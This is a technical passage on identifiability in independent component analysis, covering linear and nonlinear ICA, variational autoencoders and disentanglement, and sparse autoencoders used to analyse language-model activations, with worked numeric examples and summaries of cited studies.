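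Another approach is maximum likelihood, which assumes a density for each source and looks for the W that makes the data most probable. According to Hyvärinen and Oja, the assumed density need not be accurate, but it must match whether the source is super-Gaussian or sub-Gaussian, and a mistake about this gives completely wrong results. In the running example, the sources are uniform. If we assume they are Laplace and search over rotations of the whitened data, the likelihood is higher for outputs with a smaller average absolute value. This average is 0.866 for the sources and 0.816 for the equal mixtures at 45 degrees, so the search returns the two equal mixtures, which are as far from the sources as a rotation can get.

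JADE (joint approximate diagonalisation of eigenmatrices) finds all the sources at once. It uses fourth-order cumulants, which are combinations of moments that are zero across different variables when those variables are independent. JADE arranges the cumulants of the whitened data in several matrices and looks for one rotation that makes all of them as nearly diagonal as possible. The whitened PCA latents still need rotating because the average of z1²z2² is 0.784, and it would be 1 if they were independent.

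An older related method, FOBI (fourth-order blind identification), diagonalises only one matrix of fourth moments. Sources with equal kurtosis give this matrix equal eigenvalues, so FOBI cannot determine the angle in the running example. In *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (2015), Miettinen, Taskinen and colleagues compared the large-sample variances of fourth-moment estimators and found that JADE and the version of FastICA that estimates all sources together did best in most cases. Their theory assumes finite eighth moments, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack. JADE also relies on fourth powers, so it is sensitive to outliers, as kurtosis is.

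### More sensors than sources, and noise

The square model has as many sensors as sources, but extra sensors cause no difficulty when there is no noise. In the hundred-sensor example, PCA reduces the readings to two coordinates without loss. If the disturbances e1 and e2 are uniform, whitening those coordinates gives a square problem with one unknown angle. Having more sources than sensors is harder, because no matrix can turn the observations back into the sources.

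Noise n changes the model to x = As + n and affects both whitening and unmixing. Suppose independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.1 is added to each of the two observed variables in the running example. The covariance matrix now includes the noise, so whitening no longer makes the mixing matrix orthogonal. The whitened columns meet at about 84 degrees instead of 90, so no rotation can align with both. An algorithm that allows only rotations will therefore be slightly wrong even with unlimited data.

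This error comes from the algorithm and can be avoided in principle. Forré proves that A and the source distributions remain identifiable under Gaussian noise, even correlated noise, if A has independent columns and no source contains an independent Gaussian part. Uniform sources meet the second condition because their range is bounded, and an independent Gaussian part would make it unlimited. Extra sensors also help if the noise is independent and equally strong across all hundred, because we can estimate its variance from the 98 directions without sources and subtract it before whitening.

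Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that even when A is known exactly, the source values cannot be recovered exactly, because the noise in each observation is unknown. In the noisy running example, applying the true inverse of A estimates e1 with an error variance of 0.1 and e2 with one of about 0.46. The estimate of e2 is worse because it is the difference between two noisy, strongly correlated readings, and multiplying that difference to restore its scale also amplifies the noise.

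When Gaussian noise fills the dimensions that contain no sources, Hyvärinen and Oja suggest searching for non-Gaussian directions until none are left. *Linear Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Maximum Likelihood* (2015) develops a model for this approach and proves results on its identifiability. Algorithms that search for non-Gaussian directions also return an answer when the data do not follow the ICA model. The directions they return are then unusually non-Gaussian and may be useful for plotting the data, but they need not correspond to any sources.

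### Independent components and interventions

ICA can separate real signals well. Hyvärinen and Oja describe a recording of the magnetic fields around a volunteer's head, made with 122 sensors. The experimenters asked the volunteer to blink, move the eyes sideways and bite, and placed a digital watch a metre away. FastICA found separate components for the blinks, the eye movements, the heartbeat and the watch, and two for the muscles used in biting. The experimenters could name the components because they had arranged most of the causes.

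They had less evidence for interpreting the components in another application, the weekly cash flow of 40 shops in one retail chain over 140 weeks. Of the five components that FastICA extracted, two followed holidays such as Christmas and one followed the slower seasonal cycle. Hyvärinen and Oja suggest that another might reflect the chain's position relative to its competitors, but allow for other interpretations. Even if they are right, the chain could not predict from this component what would happen if it cut its prices. The component's scale is arbitrary, and the ICA model does not specify which action would raise it by one unit or what else that action would change.

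Hyvärinen and colleagues note that structural causal models, unlike latent variable models such as ICA, also describe the effects of interventions. Suppose x1 and x2 are the signals from two microphones instead of a cause and its effect. One speaker reaches both microphones, with weights 1 and 0.8, and another reaches only the second, with weight 0.6. If the speakers' signals have the same uniform distributions as e1 and e2, the recordings have the same distribution as the data in the running example, and ICA returns the same A. But setting the first microphone's signal to 1 doesn't change the second's, whereas setting x1 to 1 in the running example raises the mean of x2 to 0.8.

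## Why independence is not enough when the mixing is nonlinear

The signals of two speakers add up in a microphone, but the position and brightness of an object do not add up in the pixels of a photograph. Nonlinear ICA therefore replaces x = As with

x = f(s)

where the mixing function f can be any smooth, invertible function and the sources s are still independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that independence no longer identifies the sources in this model, whatever distributions they have. The argument rests on a construction that Darmois published in the early 1950s and that Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised in 1999.

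### The Darmois construction

Take two observed variables with a continuous joint distribution. Replace x1 with its cumulative probability, and replace x2 with its cumulative probability among cases that have the same x1:

u1 = P(X1 ≤ x1), u2 = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1)

The second number, u2, is a case's rank among cases with the same x1. These ranks are uniform between 0 and 1 for every value of x1, so knowing x1 does not help predict u2, and u1 and u2 are independent. This reasoning does not depend on the true sources.

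In the running example, the rank of x2 for a given x1 depends only on e2. The construction therefore returns both sources up to a change of scale and origin:

u1 = 1/2 + e1/(2√3), u2 = 1/2 + e2/(2√3)

This works only because we started with the cause. If we start with x2 instead, we get

v1 = P(X2 ≤ x2), v2 = P(X1 ≤ x1 | X2 = x2)

v1 and v2 are also independent and uniform, but v1 depends only on x2, which mixes both sources. When x2 lies between about −0.35 and 0.35, which happens in a quarter of cases, v2 is e2 rescaled with its sign flipped. For other values of x2, v2 depends on both sources. Raising e1 from 0 to 1 while e2 stays at 0 shows how the two codes differ.

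| Code | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from x1: (u1, u2) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.79, 0.50) |
| Starting from x2: (v1, v2) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.77, 0.64) |

Both codes allow perfect reconstruction, and we can stretch both to run from −√3 to √3, like the true sources. Independence gives no reason to prefer either. As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, one could also start from another function of x1 and x2, such as their sum, so there are infinitely many independent codes. Linear ICA avoids the problem because it considers only codes that a matrix can produce, and no matrix produces v1 and v2.

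The second code also defines a causal model with the arrow reversed, in which x2 is a function of v1, and x1 is a function of x2 and v2. The disturbances v1 and v2 are independent. So if the equations can take any form, both causal directions can be modeled with independent disturbances.

### The variational autoencoder

Many attempts to learn independent latents use the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2014. Its encoder outputs a mean μj and a standard deviation σj for each latent instead of a single number. Training draws the latent from the Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder has to rebuild the input from the noisy draw. A penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, pulls each of these Gaussians toward a fixed prior, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1:

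loss = reconstruction error + ½ Σ (μj² + σj² − log σj² − 1)

A latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input adds nothing to the penalty, but it carries no information. A latent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 2.3. Because greater precision increases the penalty, the network uses it for latents that improve the reconstruction. A common variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty by a constant β.

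A VAE resembles nonlinear ICA because its latents are independent under the prior. But a Gaussian prior has the same rotational symmetry that makes linear ICA fail on Gaussian sources. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove that rotating the encoder's output and having the decoder rotate it back changes neither the likelihood of the data nor the lower bound on it that a VAE optimises. In a code for faces, for example, such a rotation could mix head angle, skin brightness and hair length in every latent.

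A non-Gaussian prior isn't enough to recover the sources when the decoder is flexible, because a wrong code can also match the source distributions. In *PDGMM-VAE*, Wei and Sun (2026) give each latent its own adjustable mixture-of-Gaussians prior, which can approximate almost any continuous distribution. They caution that this flexibility does not by itself guarantee recovery of the sources.

### Gaussianise, rotate and return

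Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into a general theorem. For any two or more independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many invertible functions produce new factors that have the same joint distribution, but each new factor depends on every old one almost everywhere. The new factors are therefore entangled with the old ones, whereas in a disentangled code, changing one factor changes only one latent.

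To build such a function, the proof first converts each factor into a standard Gaussian using its cumulative probability. It then multiplies the Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, which mixes them but leaves them independent standard Gaussians. Finally, it reverses the first step, which restores the original distributions.

With a 45-degree rotation, the sources of the running example go through these stages when e1 is 1 and e2 is 0:

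(1, 0) → (0.80, 0) → (0.57, 0.57) → (0.74, 0.74)

The point (0, 0) does not move, so changing e1 alone moves both new latents by 0.74. Converting to Gaussians before rotating, and back afterwards, keeps the new latents independent and uniform between −√3 and √3, whereas linear ICA would detect a plain rotation of e1 and e2. A decoder that reverses these steps and then applies the mixing matrix generates the same data as before.

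A code that isolates the factors of one of these models therefore mixes all the factors of the other, and the data cannot determine which model is true. Locatello and colleagues conclude that successful disentanglement requires assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state them. They allow that it may still be possible in practice, because real processes may have structure that a method can exploit.

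### An experiment with 12,000 models

The same researchers then tested how well the 2018 methods worked in practice. They trained six variants of the VAE on seven sets of images, with six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had ten latents and the same convolutional architecture. The images had known factors, such as an object's shape, size and position, so the researchers could score each code on six measures of disentanglement.

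The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. With a lucky seed, a run with a poor setting could outscore one with a good setting. Measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not consistently track the scores, so a user without labels could not reliably pick out the good runs.

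Transferring settings between datasets helped little. Locatello and colleagues chose the best setting for one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model on another seed. When the dataset and measure stayed the same, the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset and to 54.9 per cent when both could change.

Most of the methods made the latents less correlated, but only in the noisy samples that the decoder receives. Researchers usually take the encoder's means as the code, and correlations between the means generally rose with stronger regularisation, except in a method that penalises them directly. The scores also depend on how disentanglement is defined. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures do not always agree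 on which codes are disentangled.

### Why VAEs often find principal axes

The best runs of these methods still produced codes in which single latents controlled recognisable features, such as the direction a face is looking. An objective that ignores rotations would not explain this. Rolínek and colleagues attribute it to the diagonal covariance matrix that programmers give the encoder's noise for convenience, which means that a standard VAE adds noise to each latent separately. Rotating the code would generally require correlated noise, which this encoder cannot produce, so the objective is no longer symmetric under rotation.

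The noise favours particular axes. Let Jj be the column of slopes that describes how the decoder's output responds to a small change in latent j. The noise then adds about

Σ σj² ‖Jj‖²

to the reconstruction error. The penalty on precision prevents the network from shrinking every σj to zero. For a given total penalty, the network does best by giving little noise to latents with a large effect on the output and more to the others. After this adjustment, the remaining error depends on the product of the column lengths. Among all rotations of the code, the product is smallest when the columns are perpendicular, as they are in PCA.

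In the running example, this mechanism moves training away from the true sources, e1 and e2. Suppose the decoder is linear and the latents have variance 1. If the latents are e1 and e2, the decoder's columns are (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.6), and the product of their squared lengths is 0.59. For the whitened principal components, the product is 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. At the same penalty, the noise adds 28 per cent more error when the latents are the true sources than when they are the principal components.

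The same preference can help with images if the true factors change the pixels in roughly perpendicular directions. Success on such images is evidence about how those factors affect pixels, and may not carry over to variables that influence one another.

### Time and auxiliary variables

Sources can become identifiable again if the data contain more than independent draws from one distribution. Each source in a recording, for example, may depend on its own past. Independent sources are independent of each other at every time lag as well as at the same moment, so a wrong code must meet many more conditions. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a 2017 result by Hyvärinen and Morioka for stationary time series. If the dependence over time is strong enough and sufficiently non-Gaussian, the data determine each source up to order and a monotonic transformation.

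Another approach uses an observed auxiliary variable u that changes the distributions of the sources but not the mixing function. It might be the time segment of a recording, the patient in a medical study or the country in an international one. Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) built this idea into the identifiable VAE, or iVAE, whose prior depends on u. The sources must be independent once u is known, and in the simplest version the log density of each source has the form

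log p(si | u) = bi(si) + λi(u) qi(si) + a term that depends only on u

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch why this helps. Suppose two models fit the data for every value of u. Each gives the log density of x as a sum of these terms plus the logarithm of a Jacobian determinant, which accounts for how the mixing function stretches space. The determinant makes nonlinear mixing hard to analyse, but it does not depend on u. Subtracting the equation for one value of u from the equations for the others therefore removes the determinant and the bi. This leaves linear equations that connect the functions qi(si) in one model with those in the other. If these equations can be solved, the two sets of functions differ only by a linear map, which linear ICA can remove. This last step requires an extra independence assumption that the stronger theorem behind iVAE does not need.

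Solving them requires enough variation in u. The changes in the λi must form a matrix of full rank, so n sources need at least n + 1 different segments. Suppose e1 and e2 are Gaussian within each segment and only their variances change, so that qi(si) is si². Variances of (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) in three segments satisfy the condition, but (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9) do not, because the two variances always change together. Adding more segments of this kind would not help. In the first case, the theorem recovers only e1² and e2², so the signs of e1 and e2 remain unknown.

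The assumption that u does not affect the mixing function is hard to check from the observations. If the camera changes with each patient, the mixing changes along with the sources and the proof no longer applies. The theory also assumes that training finds the true distribution of the data. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, point out that a VAE optimises only a lower bound on the likelihood, and that it is still unknown how the gap between the bound and the likelihood affects identifiability.

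### Restricted decoders

Without time structure or an auxiliary variable, one can instead restrict the mixing function f. It is hard to exclude the wrong codes this way without also excluding all interesting nonlinear functions. For example, Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if there are as many observed variables as sources and the Jacobian matrix of f is orthogonal everywhere, f must be linear apart from a shift.

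Under a weaker condition, f may stretch space by different amounts at different points, as long as it stretches equally in all directions at each point. Such functions are called conformal maps. Manring and Huang cite a 2022 proof by Buchholz and colleagues that the sources are identifiable when f is conformal. But even linear mixing can violate this condition. The mixing matrix in the running example scales one direction by 1.34 and another by 0.45, so it is not conformal.

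Another option is to restrict how many observed variables a single source influences, as in work by Moran and colleagues that Hyvärinen and colleagues mention. Kivva and colleagues (2022) instead assumed a piecewise linear mixing function and independent sources that each follow a mixture of Gaussians. Together, these assumptions identify the sources up to order, scale and shift.

Manring and Huang reverse this combination of a smooth density and a mixing function with kinks. They assume that the mixing function is real analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes it near every point, and that the source density has a kink, as the Laplace density does at its peak. If two models fit the data, some function h turns the sources of one into those of the other, and

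Σ log p(si) − Σ log p(hi(s)) = log |det Jh(s)|

The right side is smooth, so the kinks on the left must cancel. For two Laplace sources centred at zero, the kinks lie on the lines s1 = 0 and s2 = 0. The function h must map this pair of lines onto itself, so it cannot rotate the sources. A power series argument then shows that h can only reorder the sources, flip their signs or shift them. The theorem assumes all the sources share one known density.

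The uniform sources in the running example do not qualify. Their density changes only at the edges of the square, so the Gaussianise-and-rotate function is analytic everywhere inside it.

In simulations with 15 Laplace sources, the latents learned by networks with smooth activation functions had average correlations with the true sources of 0.97 for one type of mixing and 0.93 for another. With Gaussian sources, the averages were about 0.51 and 0.50. With Laplace sources cut off at −2 and 2, they were only 0.48 and 0.47, although the theorem covers these sources. Manring and Huang explain that on a bounded range, analytic functions can approximate the forbidden re-codings arbitrarily well. A network can therefore get very close to a wrong solution that it cannot reach exactly.

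They also fitted ten models to the daily returns of 15 companies between 1999 and 2026. The latents of different runs had an average correlation of 0.87 with a Laplace prior and 0.52 with a Gaussian prior. This is evidence that the latents are reproducible, but it doesn't show whether they are correct, because nobody knows the true sources of stock returns.

### ICA on the codes of trained autoencoders

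Nelson and colleagues call the first of these properties statistical identifiability and the second structural identifiability. They train an ordinary autoencoder whose decoder roughly preserves distances, then apply linear ICA to its code. When there are more observed variables than latents, such a decoder can still be nonlinear. For example, rolling a sheet of paper into a tube curves it but doesn't change distances along the paper.

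The Gaussianise-and-rotate function badly distorts distances. In the running example, it acts as a plain rotation near the centre of the square, but at e1 = 1.65 and e2 = 0 it stretches a small step in e1 to about 2.7 times its length. A decoder that roughly preserves distances cannot undo such uneven stretching, so requiring such a decoder rules out this re-coding.

Their first theorem limits how far the codes of two such networks can differ. Suppose that the networks have the same outputs and that, for small steps in the code, their decoders change lengths by at most a factor of 1 + L in either direction. The translation from one code to the other then also roughly preserves distances, and an existing theorem on such functions implies that it is close to a rigid motion. After the best rotation, reflection and shift, the two codes differ by at most

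ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the set of codes and c depends on the number of latents. The theorem also requires a smooth, invertible decoder and a set of codes without holes or dents.

With three latents, c is about 18.8, which makes the guarantee very loose. If the decoder changes lengths by up to 10 per cent, the theorem permits a difference more than eight times the diameter of the whole code. To guarantee a difference below a tenth of the diameter, the decoder would have to preserve lengths to within about 0.0014 per cent. The theorem explains why agreement should improve as decoders come closer to preserving lengths, but experiments are needed to establish how well realistic networks agree.

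A second theorem shows that if whitening and ICA have a clearly defined optimum, they remove the remaining rotation, up to the order and signs of the latents, and keep small differences between the codes small. A third theorem shows when the latents match the true sources and not just each other. The sources must be independent and non-Gaussian, the network must reconstruct its input perfectly, and both the decoder and the real process must roughly preserve distances. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. The mixing in the running example is far from distance-preserving, yet linear ICA recovers the sources because whitening removes any linear distortion.

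Nelson and colleagues first tested ICA on pairs of existing networks and found that a good part of the disagreement between each pair's codes remained. Their benchmark was the best rigid alignment, which requires comparing both codes directly. ICA on each code separately achieved 25 per cent of the benchmark's improvement for a pair of small language models, 40 per cent for a pair of image classifiers, and up to 59 per cent for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images.

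They then trained autoencoders on four image datasets with known factors, changing only the strength of weight decay. The table compares the modularity of the codes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the results for a competing method that restricts each latent to a small set of values.

| Dataset | Autoencoder | Autoencoder + ICA | β-VAE | Quantised latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
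| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

ICA gave large improvements on the three sets of computer-generated images but made almost no difference on MPI3D, which contains photographs of a real robot arm. The method matched or beat the β-VAE on the rendered images, but the quantised latents did at least as well on every dataset. These are again best-case scores for models chosen using the true factors, so they do not solve the selection problem that Locatello and colleagues found.

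The last test used microscope images of cells, in some of which researchers had disrupted one of six genes. Differences between experimental batches also affect such images and can hide the biological effect. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes of a large masked autoencoder to detect the disrupted cells, and tested them on unseen plates of cells. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. For the gene MTOR, the score was 0.663 with the original code, 0.690 after whitening and 0.705 after whitening and ICA. Across the six genes, adding ICA raised the score by 0.004 to 0.025 over whitening alone.

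A random rotation of the whitened code scored lower than ICA for every gene, although it contains the same information. The classifiers were decision trees that split on one latent at a time, so they benefit when a few latents contain most of the relevant signal. ICA concentrated the signal this way, which makes its axes useful for separating biology from batch effects. But the true factors behind these images are unknown, so the experiment cannot establish that any single latent corresponds to one biological process.

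## What overcomplete models recover, including sparse autoencoders

The methods so far assume at least as many observed variables as sources. When the sources outnumber the observed variables, the mixing matrix A in x = As has more columns than rows, so it has no inverse. The data can still determine A under suitable conditions, but not the values of the sources.

### Three sources behind two variables

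Take two observed variables and three independent sources:

x1 = s1 + s3

x2 = s2 + s3

Suppose we observe x = (2, 1). If s3 = t, then s1 = 2 − t and s2 = 1 − t, so every value of t fits. For example, s = (2, 1, 0) and s = (1, 0, 1) both reproduce the observation exactly.

ICA's usual search for the least Gaussian direction does not help. A weighted sum of the observed variables is

w1 x1 + w2 x2 = w1 s1 + w2 s2 + (w1 + w2) s3

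If two of the three weights on the right are zero, the third is zero too. Every such sum therefore contains at least two sources, so no direction isolates a single source.

A common remedy is to pick the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. That sum is 3 for (2, 1, 0) and 2 for (1, 0, 1), the smallest of any solution. This rule amounts to assuming that the sources follow Laplace distributions of equal scale and choosing their most probable values. Both solutions fit the data equally well, so the choice between them comes from the assumed prior. If the true values were (2, 1, 0), the rule would give the shared source s3 a value of 1 even though it was inactive.

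Even a correct prior leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the sources are Laplace with variance 1, the chosen solution has only about four times the probability density of (2, 1, 0). Even with A and all three distributions known, the estimate of s3 would still have a standard deviation of about 0.6. Counting the active sources doesn't single out one solution, since (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 2) each have two.

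### Why the mixing matrix is still identifiable

*Identifiability, Separability, and Uniqueness of Linear ICA Models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2004) showed that the mixing matrix A can be identifiable even when the sources are not. In Forré's version of the theorem, the sources must be independent and non-Gaussian, and no two columns of A may be proportional. Any two such models with the same data distribution then have the same number of sources and the same columns, up to order, sign and scale. The condition on the columns is necessary because two sources with proportional columns could be combined into one.

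In the three-source example, fourth-order cumulants, which JADE also uses, are enough to find the direction of the shared column. Suppose the shared source has excess kurtosis κ and enters x1 with weight a and x2 with weight b. The other two sources each affect only one variable, so they contribute nothing to cumulants that involve both variables. The cumulant with x1 twice and x2 twice is a²b²κ, and the one with x1 once and x2 three times is ab³κ. Dividing the second by the first gives b/a, which determines the direction and equals 1 in this example. This shortcut requires a nonzero κ and the knowledge that only one source is shared, whereas the general proof uses the whole distribution.

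The theorem constrains the source distributions less tightly, fixing each source's characteristic function near zero only up to multiplication by the exponential of a polynomial.

### Estimating an overcomplete mixing matrix

Lewicki and Sejnowski (2000), in *Learning Overcomplete Representations*, estimated A by alternating between two steps. The first finds the most probable sources behind each observation, given the current A and a sparse prior such as the Laplace. The second adjusts A to make the data more probable, using a Gaussian approximation around those source values.

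A more flexible approach gives each source a mixture-of-Gaussians distribution, but the number of combinations of Gaussians grows exponentially with the number of sources. Ten sources with three Gaussians each produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Ding, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood-Free Overcomplete ICA and Applications in Causal Discovery*, note that the usual approximations lose accuracy. Their method avoids computing a likelihood. A small neural network for each source turns Gaussian noise into artificial source values, and the mixing matrix A combines these into artificial observations. Training adjusts A and the networks until the artificial data match the real data in distribution.

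In simulations with Laplace sources, Ding and colleagues compared the mean squared error of the matrices estimated by their method and by one based on mixtures of Gaussians. With two observed variables and four sources, the errors were 0.005 and 0.018, respectively. With five observed variables and ten sources, they were almost equal, at 0.0059 and 0.0063. These results are optimistic because the researchers avoided local optima by starting from the true matrix plus a large amount of noise, which is impossible with real data, where the true matrix is unknown.

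Local optima are common because, unlike in square ICA, whitening does not reduce finding A to finding a rotation. Three columns in a plane, for example, cannot all be perpendicular. The estimated value of each source also depends on every column. One estimated column can settle between two true columns while two others settle on the same true column, and any small change may then worsen the fit. *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models*, a 2006 paper that used overcomplete ICA to find causal graphs with hidden variables, reported no method known to be reliable in high dimensions. It suggested splitting the problem into smaller ones when each hidden variable affects only a few observed variables.

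### From ICA to an overcomplete autoencoder

Square ICA on whitened data keeps the rows of the unmixing matrix W perpendicular, so that different latents find different sources. With more latents than observed variables, this is impossible. Le and colleagues (2011), in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, replaced the requirement with a reconstruction error:

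minimise λ Σ ‖x − WᵀWx‖² + Σ Σ log cosh(wjᵀx)

The first sum runs over observations and the second over observations and latents, and wjᵀx is latent j. This is an autoencoder with encoder W, decoder Wᵀ and a smooth version of the absolute-value penalty. The reconstruction term discourages solutions in which all the latents have the same direction, and the penalty makes the latents sparse.

This method, called reconstruction ICA, has two limits. Each latent is a weighted sum of the observed variables, so no latent can isolate a source in the three-source example, even if the decoder has the right columns. The penalty also suits only sparse sources. In the whitened running example with a high λ, two latents would become the equal mixtures at 45 degrees, as they did under the Laplace likelihood.

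### Sparse autoencoders on language models

Researchers now use overcomplete autoencoders mainly to analyse language models. At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of numbers called activations. A single entry often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more features than the vector has entries by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few features at a time. If this is right, the activation vector is a sparse mixture of many hidden quantities.

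A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this mixture. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its standard form:

z = ReLU(Wenc x + benc), x̂ = Wdec z + bdec

minimise Σ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ Σ zj

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so latents can be exactly zero. The columns of Wdec are the directions of the features, and together they form the dictionary. Training keeps each column at length 1, since the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and enlarging the columns. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input.

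This objective rewards sparsity and doesn't require independence, which affects the features the SAE finds. In the three-source example, rescaling the third column to length 1 changes the third source's value from 1 to √2, so the penalty for x = (2, 1) is 3 for the first solution and 2.41 for the second. If the SAE has a spare latent, it can point that latent in the direction of (2, 1) and reconstruct the observation with it alone, for a penalty of 2.24. By the triangle inequality, a single latent in the direction of an observation never has a higher penalty than several latents that add up to it.

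Leask and colleagues illustrate the result with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one for the blue square. The second code is sparser, but the six original features describe how the data vary.

To look for such combinations in practice, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder columns of an SAE for the language model GPT-2 Small. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of them active for each column, and explained 55 per cent of the variance in the columns. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. They also inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some improved the reconstruction by adding information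 that the smaller SAEs had missed. A larger dictionary therefore contains both new features and new combinations of old ones, and the objective does not determine a correct size.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives such effects from the conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy. One condition is that no latent may be active only when another is active. Suppose one latent stands for base64 text and another for digits in base64 text. If their columns are perpendicular and both latents equal 1, the penalty is 2. A single latent that covers both has a penalty of √2, so training moves toward separate latents for different kinds of base64 text. A missing general base64 latent is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the general concept. Dorrell also shows that independent sparse features are stable under the objective, and that a dictionary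 optimal for its training data satisfies the conditions less well the more a dataset differs from that data.

### When a dictionary is identifiable

Dictionary learning theory separates the problem of finding the code when the dictionary is known from that of finding the dictionary itself. For the first problem, *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition for the code to be unique. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no observation has two different codes with at most m active latents. In the three-source example, any two columns are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the code is unique when one source is active but not when two are.

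Finding the spark of a large dictionary is computationally intractable, so researchers often use the restricted isometry property instead:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here D is the dictionary, and this condition must hold for every sufficiently sparse z. The condition prevents different sparse codes from producing nearly the same output. In the example with columns of length 1, the difference between the two competing codes is (1, 1, −√2). Its squared length is 4, but the dictionary maps it to zero.

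Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. Overcomplete ICA has a similar limit, since the data can determine the mixing matrix A but not the sources s. They also show that both dictionary and codes are nearly the same in every run if the reconstruction error is low, the restricted isometry property holds approximately for the combinations of latents that actually occur, and those combinations vary enough that no two latents always appear together.

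Results about the true features need stronger assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves unique recovery when almost every input has at most one active feature and no two feature directions have a positive inner product. In n dimensions, at most 2n directions can satisfy the second condition, whereas SAEs for language models often have 16 to 64 times as many latents as dimensions. If the networks have close to that many features, the theorem does not apply to them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of features to be unknown and to exceed the number of dimensions, but it limits how many can be active in one data point and identifies only a minimal set.

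All these results also assume that activations are linear mixtures. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is adequate for large networks. For smooth, invertible nonlinear mixing, they prove that under basic conditions one can separate the latents that two sets of observed variables share from those that affect only one set. This result is weaker than the linear ones because individual latents within a group may remain mixed.

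### Do different runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, directly tested whether two SAEs learn the same latents. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired the latents of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

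Two SAE runs shared only 42 per cent of their latents. In a comparison of nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. For the larger model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, two runs shared 30 per cent. The overlap fell with more latents and rose with longer training. Many of the unshared latents had clear interpretations, so an interpretable latent is not necessarily reproducible.

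Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used 96 TopK SAEs to estimate how often each latent reappears across runs. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and used activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. A latent counted as reappearing in another run if any of that run's decoder columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, latents reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs. This figure can't be compared directly with the 42 per cent above, because the models, layers and matching rules differ. The researchers called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

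| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The hierarchical version trains one dictionary for several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. The ReLU SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs.

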